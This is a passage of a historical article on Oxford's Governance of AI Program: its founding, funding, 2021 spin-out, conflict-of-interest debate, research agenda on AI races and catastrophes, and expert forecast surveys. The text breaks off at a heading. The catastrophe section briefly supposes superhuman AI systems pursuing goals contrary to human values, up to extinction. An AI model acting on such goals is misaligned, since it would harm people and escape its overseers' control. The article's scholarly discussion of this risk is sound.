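# The Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2017–2021

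## What was the Governance of AI Program, and why did it leave Oxford?

The Governance of AI Program was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied how governments, companies and international bodies might steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set it up in 2017 inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was renamed the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Staff called both the Oxford group and the nonprofit GovAI. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Very few academics worked on it when the group began.

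The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom also hired computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, asked none of them to teach, and had them work on very large questions about the human future. The main one was existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. AI became a main concern from about 2011. FHI took on its first technical safety researchers around then, and in 2014 Bostrom published the bestseller *Superintelligence*, about what might happen if machines became smarter than people.

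The step from safety to governance came a little later. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls a growing sense among staff that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy safe systems was a separate set of problems. A safe design doesn't help if the leading developer won't use it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled one reason a developer might not. When safety work takes time and the winner takes all, competitors may favour speed over caution. Engineering can't remove that pressure, because it comes from the competition between developers.

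### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe came to the subject from the study of war. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*, he worked at Yale on peace between great powers, and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting. In 2016 he started a Global Politics of AI Research Group there. Ben Garfinkel, who later ran the independent GovAI, was a founding member.

The Yale group and FHI overlapped from the start. According to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*, Dafoe, Bostrom and FHI's project manager Carrick Flynn released a joint working paper on policy for machine superintelligence in December 2016. When Dafoe spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, the host introduced him as a Yale assistant professor who was also helping FHI build what was then called the "AI Politics and Policy Group". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund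 the ways of doing the most good, and it supplied much of the program's audience and money.) The move to England had a budget by July 2017. *Yale University*, Good Ventures' record of two gifts to Yale worth $299,320, lists funding for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for a year's work partly at FHI. FHI announced the Governance of AI Program in its news for the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors.

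Sources give at least three founding dates for the program. GovAI's website gives 2018 and treats the Oxford program of 2017 and the Yale group of 2016 as two earlier bodies that it succeeded. FHI's staff date the program to 2017. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018) describes it as an outgrowth of Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which Creighton dates to 2015 and Sandberg to 2016. That centre was a joint Oxford-Cambridge project on long-term AI policy. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar 2016) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $1.5 million for it.

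Little besides the name changed in 2018, which resolves most of the confusion about when GovAI began. In that year's annual report, GovAI presented "Center for the Governance of AI" as a new name, adopted to signal growth. The team kept its director, its host and its work in progress. As a research group at Oxford, it therefore began in 2017, although the people involved go back to 2016.

### Staff and fellows

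GovAI's core team stayed small while its network of affiliates grew. GovAI reported five full-time researchers in 2018, plus an unspecified number of affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. It reported seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators for 2019, and nine and 21 for 2020. Sandberg calls GovAI the largest team at FHI, which had around 40 staff at its peak.

Dafoe told the University of Oxford's research website that the program had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Its early members partly fit that description, though international politics was the most prominent field. Jade Leung was writing a doctorate in international relations, and Flynn had a law degree from Yale. Bostrom remembered Flynn arriving to volunteer for the lowliest office tasks. Baobao Zhang ran surveys of public and expert opinion. Jeffrey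 Ding studied China's AI policy and translated Chinese writing about it for a weekly newsletter that had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. That year, Toby Shevlane joined as a researcher, and Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot became doctoral scholars. Leung and Markus Anderljung also managed projects, and when Leung left in 2020, Alexis Carlier joined as a project manager.

Many of the affiliates were employed elsewhere. By 2020 they included people at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies whose conduct the program studied, and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The annual reports include affiliates' publications, so the lists of output reflect the work of a wider network more than that of the nine people in Oxford. For example, one report published in 2020 had 59 authors, of whom three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

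The clearest sign of demand is the fellowship, a short stay for people at the start of their careers. The program launched it in 2019, received over 250 applications, and took five fellows that summer, at most 2 per cent of applicants. In 2020 it took seven at an acceptance rate of around 5 per cent, which implies roughly 140 applicants. The drop in applications may mean little, given the pandemic. In both years the group turned away far more people than it could house, and Dafoe repeatedly mentioned in his reports the wish to hire.

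### Grants to FHI and grants to the program

In July 2018, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended grants of up to £13,428,434 over three years to FHI as a whole, not just to the Governance of AI Program. The grант-maker recorded in *Future of Humanity Institute* that the money was for work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for research on what matters most to humanity's long-run prospects. Some of the largest portions were for training young researchers and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The Oxford Martin School, in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), called the £13.3 million the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million committed up front.

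Part of the rest depended on successful hiring, but Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it. There is no record of how much the governance program drew from the grant before then. The program also had a share of an earlier general grant to FHI of £1,620,452, which Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended in March 2017.

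Grants to the program by name were much smaller. After the $299,320 to Yale, Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. The Future of Life Institute gave $276,000 for work on Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide states' approaches to governing them (Future of Life Institute, *Governance of AI Programme*, 2023). In May 2020 Open Philanthropy added $450,000 through a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Two visiting senior fellows, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, and a visiting researcher, Eoghan Stafford, arrived that year.

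These four grants total roughly $1.46 million between 2017 and 2020. The team and Zhang also shared a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, and in its reports the team thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council without giving amounts. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, the year it left Oxford. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because FHI's general funds covered part of the group's costs at Oxford. Still, the group evidently had donors willing to give more than it had been able to take in at the university.

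### Two accounts of the departure

In 2021 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. GovAI explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Oxford had told the group Dafoe could not hold a dual appointment, which the group needed to remain an Oxford-affiliated research centre. Staff therefore chose to set up a nonprofit. GovAI added that they had considered this before, particularly for the "much lower administrative overhead" and the room to expand, and that most members of their community already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

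In the final report, Sandberg writes that the program spun out "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". His explanation does not mention DeepMind.

The two accounts are compatible if the job offer decided when the group left and the bureaucracy made leaving attractive. There is decent support for this reading. The forum post's remark about overhead is a polite version of Sandberg's complaint. In GovAI's annual report for 2021, Garfinkel described greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising and operations as a particularly significant result of the exit. The Faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising the year before. The difference in tone is also easy to explain. When GovAI posted its announcement, five FHI staff members still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg wrote after Oxford had closed the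 institute, when he had nothing left to lose by being blunt, and he warned readers that the history would "not be unbiased, nor complete".

The two accounts differ on what would have happened without the offer. GovAI says the offer "prompted" the change, so the centre might have stayed at Oxford, at least for a time, if Dafoe had. Sandberg says the group was trying to get out. The evidence does not settle whether the staffing rule or the group's wish to leave mattered more. Oxford did not expel AI governance research, since FHI kept a governance team after the centre left.

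Oxford appears never to have published an account of the 2021 departure. Tom Ough sent the university detailed questions about its dealings with FHI for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a long article in *Asterisk*, a magazine that has received Open Philanthropy funding. Oxford replied with a general statement about the institute's closure, which is the closest it has come to an account. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Philosophy Faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

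Ough did collect some criticism of FHI from other people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member of its staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which the Faculty kept paying for. Bostrom, by all accounts, spent little time on relations with the Faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford group that studied large questions but in a more conventional academic way, got along under the same Faculty. So the rules were workable for some groups, though they suited FHI badly. FHI's staff measured administrative work in a unit they called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it once took to get a small grant into the institute's account after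 both the funder and the university had approved it.

None of this explains why Oxford refused a dual appointment, and GovAI did not report Oxford's reasons. Even a university without a cumbersome bureaucracy might hesitate to let a centre's director also work for a company in the centre's field.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

A forum reader posting as ofer raised this point in a comment on the announcement, when the plan was for Dafoe to co-lead the nonprofit while working at DeepMind. Ofer wrote that regulation of AI companies can move Alphabet's share price, so there was a seemingly severe conflict of interest in anything that GovAI "does (or avoids doing)" on the subject. Ofer quoted the part of the group's research agenda about when a state should take control of AI companies, with what legal tools, and how companies could navigate state influence, and asked how having a DeepMind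 employee as co-leader would affect that work. Ofer later withdrew a side claim that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, but kept the main one.

A GovAI staff member replied that the group would keep studying regulation, that most of its work so far had been foundational, and that it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation or praised specific actors. This was a fair description of the group's past work, since Leung had told Creighton in 2018 that the team had no policy recommendations robust and concrete enough for the near term. But the staff member also said that the group had increasingly given policymakers more concrete advice over the previous year or two, which made the objection stronger in 2021 than it would have been at the start.

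The staff member then listed safeguards that GovAI would probably adopt. No single sector, whether industry, government or academia, should hold a majority on the board. People with a clear conflict of interest would step aside from the relevant decision, such as how to rank AI companies by how responsible they were. Most collaborators would also have other employers and no close line manager at GovAI, presumably to limit any one leader's influence over them.

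After the relaunch, GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy. In a later version, it names Dafoe's DeepMind post and says that such dual roles need careful attention. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong conflict must also withhold opinions that could bias it. GovAI says it does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, which falls short of the permanent ban ofer had asked for. GovAI named one donor in its 2021 report, then removed the name at the donor's request. Staff assured ofer that the donor was a non-profit organisation with funding from outside the AI industry.

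I think the safeguards answer about half of the objection. Recusal works for an identifiable decision, like the ranking, but it does much less about projects that nobody proposes because the founder works at DeepMind, which is what ofer's phrase "avoids doing" referred to.

### The relaunch

A change in the plan probably helped more than the policy. By the time GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, Dafoe was no longer going to co-lead it. Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director. Dafoe became president, advising the organisation and collaborating on research while heading DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. The advisory board's five members were Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. Anderljung became head of policy and Carlier head of strategy. The three visitors from 2020 all took positions, with Trager and Barnhart leading teams or research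 areas.

The advisory board had limited power at first. GovAI promised to follow its recommendations, but they were not yet binding. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the nonprofit a temporary legal home as its fiscal sponsor, and under the later policy formal authority lay with the trustees of the sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures. Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind, gave up day-to-day leadership but chaired the advisory board. A board list that GovAI published under a 2024 copyright notice includes Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ord and Toner, but not Dafoe.

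The new nonprofit kept close ties to FHI. Garfinkel ran it while remaining a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI Governance Team. Ord, an FHI philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, advised it. Carlier and Anne le Roux joined its staff from FHI, and Shevlane followed later. It shared a building with FHI, Trajan House, on the outskirts of Oxford. Open Philanthropy also continued its support. In December 2021 it recommended $2,537,600 over two years, this time through the Centre for Effective Altruism instead of the university.

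### FHI after the program left

FHI had no such way around the Faculty. The freeze on hiring and fundraising, which Sandberg dates to 2020 and Ough to late 2020, continued with occasional negotiated exceptions. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy on its behalf, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's training scheme for young researchers, resigned in a letter praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticising his management. By June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level.

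In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that it did not consider him a racist and that the apology was sincere. Meanwhile, senior staff looked for ways to save the institute. They discussed appointing a separate chief executive, moving to one of the colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving Oxford altogether, as the governance group had done. None of these happened, partly because the staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection.

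Late in 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the university denied any link to the email. In a statement in the Oxford Times, a university spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so.

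## How did the program define the problem of AI governance?

Dafoe set out the program's subject in a research agenda of about fifty pages, which he first drafted in July 2017 and released as version 1.0 in August 2018. *AI Governance* (2018) defines the governance problem as the task of devising global norms, policies and institutions under which people develop and use advanced AI for the general good. By "advanced AI" Dafoe meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. They didn't need to have human-like general intelligence, because nobody knew which abilities would matter most.

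Dafoe divided the work between AI safety and AI governance. Safety researchers work on the technical question of how to build a system that behaves well, while governance researchers study the people and organisations around it, and whether they have the incentives, time, training and support to build it safely. Time pressure links the two fields. In his 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe passed on a conjecture that giving an AI system the right values may be fairly easy if developers can test the finished system thoroughly, and almost impossible if they can't. Whether they have time for that testing depends on their competitors and on governments.

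In the agenda, he took no position on how hard safety would be and listed the range of opinion. Optimists thought that preventing a catastrophe would add perhaps 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing the system. A middle group estimated 10 to 100 per cent, and pessimists estimated more. The more safety costs, the harder governance becomes, because a careful developer falls further behind a careless one.

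To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading lab a year from now. The lab concludes that a big push would probably give it new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as hacking, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first, how several small advances might combine, or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe asked what advisers should tell the lab or its government, and described AI governance as preparation for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of AI. For broader forecasts he relied on a survey of AI researchers, though he warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable.

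### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters, which he compared to the work of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the properties of the building materials, such as the price and strength of steel. AI politics corresponds to the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses, who may hurt one another in pursuing what they want from the city, and ideal governance corresponds to the master plan.

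The first technical question was how fast AI would progress, and whether it would improve gradually and unevenly or gain many abilities together. Gradual progress would give governments a chance to learn from early systems. Dafoe explained how a jump could happen with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). The inputs might be computing power, data and good algorithms. If Y and Z are 1 but X is 0, progress is 0, and when X rises to 1, so does progress. The scarce input is a bottleneck, and an idle stock of another input is an "overhang". Dafoe also asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and whether an inspector could check a machine's objectives without learning the secrets behind its capabilities.

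Under AI politics, he asked what might suddenly make governments and the public care about AI, using Sputnik as his model. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the launch, and the Eisenhower administration didn't want a space race, but public alarm changed US technology policy within months. He also asked about repression, because dictators have historically needed soldiers' consent and autonomous weapons might remove that check.

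Ideal governance starts from what people would build if they could cooperate. Its questions include which arrangements would keep dangerous AI in check while infringing least on freedom, and whether countries could commit to sharing future wealth now, while nobody knows who will own it. Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed, both in his document and among researchers. He wanted to start anyway, because it is easier to agree on principles while the stakes are low. GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, a review of 2020, described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last.

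### Four catastrophes and the race between developers

The agenda describes four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Lie detection, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to dislodge, which Dafoe called robust totalitarianism. AI could cause a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one, by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first, shifting the balance of power, or speeding up a crisis until humans can't manage it. Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't match human values, with extinction as the worst result. Even if none of this happened, people could gradually lose what they care about through what Dafoe called value erosion, in which competition puts everyone who places other values ahead of power and wealth at a disadvantage.

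Competition connects these dangers. Dafoe defined a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead. Such gains create the pressure that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled, and Dafoe thought contenders might give up transparency and public accountability as well as caution. One careful developer can't solve this alone, because slowing down may let a less careful rival take the lead. Competition therefore raises the chance of a misaligned system. It may also tempt a government to attack a rival state before that state gets too far ahead.

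If the contest continues, contenders come under pressure to sacrifice safety, and then any other value that doesn't help them win. In a later essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Dafoe gave privacy and relative equality as examples of values that global economic competition may already be eroding.

Totalitarianism fits this chain least well. Dafoe thought that competitors in a race might give up democracy for an advantage, but most of the danger he described comes from the tools of control, which a dictator can use without any foreign rival.

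Dafoe also left open how robust the usual conclusion is that a race is most dangerous when the leader's margin is small. The conclusion seems plausible, and if it holds, leading developers should arguably keep their methods from spreading, even though this would make science somewhat less open. But Dafoe cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

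All four catastrophes are externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. They also cross borders and generations. Dafoe concluded that good institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. Calling them close to sufficient was bold, since some of the opinions he listed on how difficult safety would be went as far as "near impossible". Institutions can buy time for technical work or stop a project, but they can't guarantee that the technical work succeeds.

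### Avoiding or ending a race

Dafoe expected cooperation to begin with norms, move on to limited treaties and end in institutions. He sketched four kinds of international body:

| Model | What the body would do |
|---|---|
| Safety agency | Set standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance |
| World Trade Organization or International Atomic Energy Agency | Also verify compliance, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions |
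| Enforcement body | Compel compliance with its own resources |
| Atomic Development Authority | Develop strategic AI itself and hold a monopoly on it |

Dafoe judged only the safety agency almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The last model is named after a failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. A body with that much power could itself become a tyranny, so using one to end the race might cause the first of the four catastrophes. Dafoe asked how to build a government that resists sliding into totalitarianism, but he had no answer.

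Dafoe conjectured that agreement is more likely when the parties share a strong interest in it, trust each other, know what compliance means and can easily verify it. He thought it also helps if they would lose little when a rival cheats and have few other reasons to cheat. AI looked worse than other fields on most of these points. His hopes rested on a shared fear of disaster, better technology for verification, and relations between China and the West, which he considered fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

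### Structural risk

Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. A war that starts because AI has unsettled the balance of power may involve neither. Dafoe had noted such risks in the agenda, calling them "systemic risks". In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed structural risk as a third category, for harms that arise because a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped start the war.

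Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the categories by asking how much the danger would fall if one person had acted differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but when the risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour leaves it about the same because everyone else is still under the same pressure. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

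AI can put new pressure on states. It could help one state track another's missiles and submarines so well that the second state fears losing its ability to strike back. In a crisis, that state might then escalate first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. When a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

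The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, so the categories overlap. Asking whether any given harm has structural causes is more useful than treating structural harms as a separate category. The focus on structure also gave a research group with many political scientists a distinctive contribution to make. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that social scientists and historians should join the engineers, biotechnology experts and ethicists whom AI policy initiatives already consulted.

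### A portfolio instead of a blueprint

In the 2020 essay, Dafoe saw value in three pictures of the future and argued against relying on any one of them. The first has a superintelligent machine far more capable than any human, the second has an "ecology" of many AI systems and services, and the third treats AI as a general purpose technology like electricity. If a single superintelligence is the main danger, researchers should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. If AI is more like electricity, the danger spreads across labour markets, elections, nuclear deterrence and much else, and the field needs people who understand all of these areas. Dafoe wanted the field to be what he called a Metropolis, with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an isolated Island.

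Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see the need for global control. But when governments tried to achieve it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on technical details, the beliefs of individual officials and disputes over Eastern Europe. General Leslie Groves almost wrecked the most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and its advocate, Bernard Baruch, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that a wide range of experts should be ready to adapt what they know and should have the trust of the people making decisions.

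For this reason Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research lay outside the written results, in trained people, contacts and credibility, but he gave no calculation for the figure. The belief is convenient for a group that trains people. It is also hard to test, since an author might still have learned something from writing a report that nobody uses. And it fits awkwardly with the agenda, where Dafoe wanted researchers to "blueprint" ideal institutions. He would presumably reply with the Eisenhower maxim he quoted, that plans are useless but planning is indispensable.

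### Extreme risks and present harms

Dafoe wrote in the agenda's preface that he focused on extreme risks because his readers, many of them in effective altruism, prioritized extreme stakes. This focus did not necessarily mean that such risks were probable or the most important. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine-learning conference, Dafoe listed as a common misunderstanding the idea that anyone who studies a technological risk must think it likely.

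Critics object to the selection itself. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in 2016 that such worries were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million and argued that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability secondary concerns. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, similarly argues that governments draft risk templates for hypothetical systems while the laws that protect workers and limit surveillance become increasingly inadequate.

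In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl of FHI and Whittlestone of Cambridge argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench an injustice for generations, and neither label fits research on that. By their classification, the Oxford program mostly studied long-term effects, but of AI at every level of capability. They praised Dafoe's preface for stating its focus openly, but said he could have explained his reasons more fully.

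This clears up confusion over terms, but researchers and money remain scarce. The agenda does cover surveillance, inequality and job losses, though mostly as steps towards something worse. Dafoe justified research on forms of government by its bearing on "extreme stakes", and considered questions of domestic politics generally less relevant if AI with general intelligence arrived within ten years. He best defended this focus in the Boston talk, where he said that long-term issues often look like near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold". That argument is persuasive for surveillance, where rules made now could limit a future dictator, but less so for people whom lenders' biased algorithms are already turning down.

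### The danger of talking about a race

Another objection concerns the agenda's central idea. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished a real race to develop AI from the narrative of a race, and warned that both carried risks, such as cutting corners on safety or a greater chance of conflict. A false belief that a rival is ahead can be enough to prompt an arms buildup. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles and built up their own arsenal, although the United States was ahead, as Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts.

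Dafoe knew the argument that race framing is harmful. He cited the paper that made it, asked how far policymakers already thought of AI as a race, and wrote that a race could emerge. But a researcher who wants to prevent a race has to describe one, and an official who reads the description may conclude that his country needs to win.

The concern about rhetoric has proved justified. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American officials and AI firms use competition with China as an argument against regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated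 actors". There is little reason to blame the Oxford agenda for this story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points instead to prominent promoters who stand to gain from investment and looser rules.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, goes further and doubts that the contest has the incentives of an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Dafoe's model depends on large gains from being ahead, but a country that wins the race but can't control the machine it builds may gain nothing. If so, diplomats would have less need to negotiate a truce and more need to persuade each side that slowing down is in its own interest.

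### Questions that became practical

In the passage on state control that ofer later quoted, Dafoe also asked how to close off AI research or assets such as computing power. By December 2025, US President Donald Trump had allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee (Babic and Wong 2026).

The agenda also included the question of when governments would treat AI research as a matter of national security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, though the paper argues that a race to such AI has not yet begun. When official advisers want the state to build advanced AI, it is hard to keep comparing worry about it to worry about overpopulation on Mars, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng once did.

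International control is still mostly a question for researchers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for artificial general intelligence and proposes new models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Dafoe saw similar obstacles in 2018, but he could still count fairly cooperative relations with China as an advantage, whereas the US government's AI Action Plan now has "Winning the Race" in its title.

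## What did the program's main studies find?

Dafoe co-authored the survey of AI researchers that he relied on for forecasts in his agenda. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked machine-learning researchers when machines would overtake people at various tasks. Of its five authors, Dafoe and Baobao Zhang were at Yale, while Katja Grace and Owain Evans had posts at FHI. They collected the answers in May and June 2016, slightly before the Oxford program began.

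### Forecasts by AI researchers

The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On the average curve, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10 per cent after nine years and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061.

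The team asked some respondents a nearly identical question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers should have been close, since occupations consist of tasks, but the 50 per cent date was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents also gave earlier dates when they had to name a year for a given probability than when they had to name a probability for a given year. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team averaged the two. The date of 2061 therefore depends heavily on how the team asked the question. It also combines forecasts that differed widely by region, since respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

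Four in five researchers didn't answer, so those who did may not have been representative. The team compared respondents with 399 researchers who hadn't replied, and found that respondents had fewer citations and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). This probably made little difference, because neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast. The comparison can't rule out that people with strong views on AI were more likely to answer, although the invitation didn't mention the topic.

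Grace and others have repeated the survey several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers from six publication venues took part.

| Survey year | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
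| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in one year, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs remained. The format of the question also still affected the forecasts. In 2023, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years with one format and 34 with another.

Expert opinion hasn't kept changing that quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the one from 2016. Lifland, Halstead and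 colleagues expect much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Respondents in 2016 expected it to take between 80 and 124 years to automate the AI researcher's job, depending on where they had studied.

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of these forecasts were badly wrong. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050, and to routinely prove publishable theorems in about 2059. But in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Respondents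 were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. In 2023 researchers still listed this as likely within ten years.

Later respondents made the same mistake about mathematics, despite having better evidence. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize type in about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on one panel put the chance of this happening by 2040 at only 30 per cent.

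This supports Dafoe's warning that such forecasts were unreliable, though it does not refute the date of 2061, because the definition also includes every physical task. For abstract work, progress came sooner than forecast, which strengthened his case for early preparation.

In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48 per cent wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 questionnaire, like earlier ones, had many questions written from a "doomer" perspective, and that for some of them respondents had to assume someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. His criticism is fair for the questions about extinction but hardly applies to those about milestones. Researchers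 have since become more worried about the pace of development. In 2023 they disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better, and by November 2026 more than half of those in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

### American public opinion

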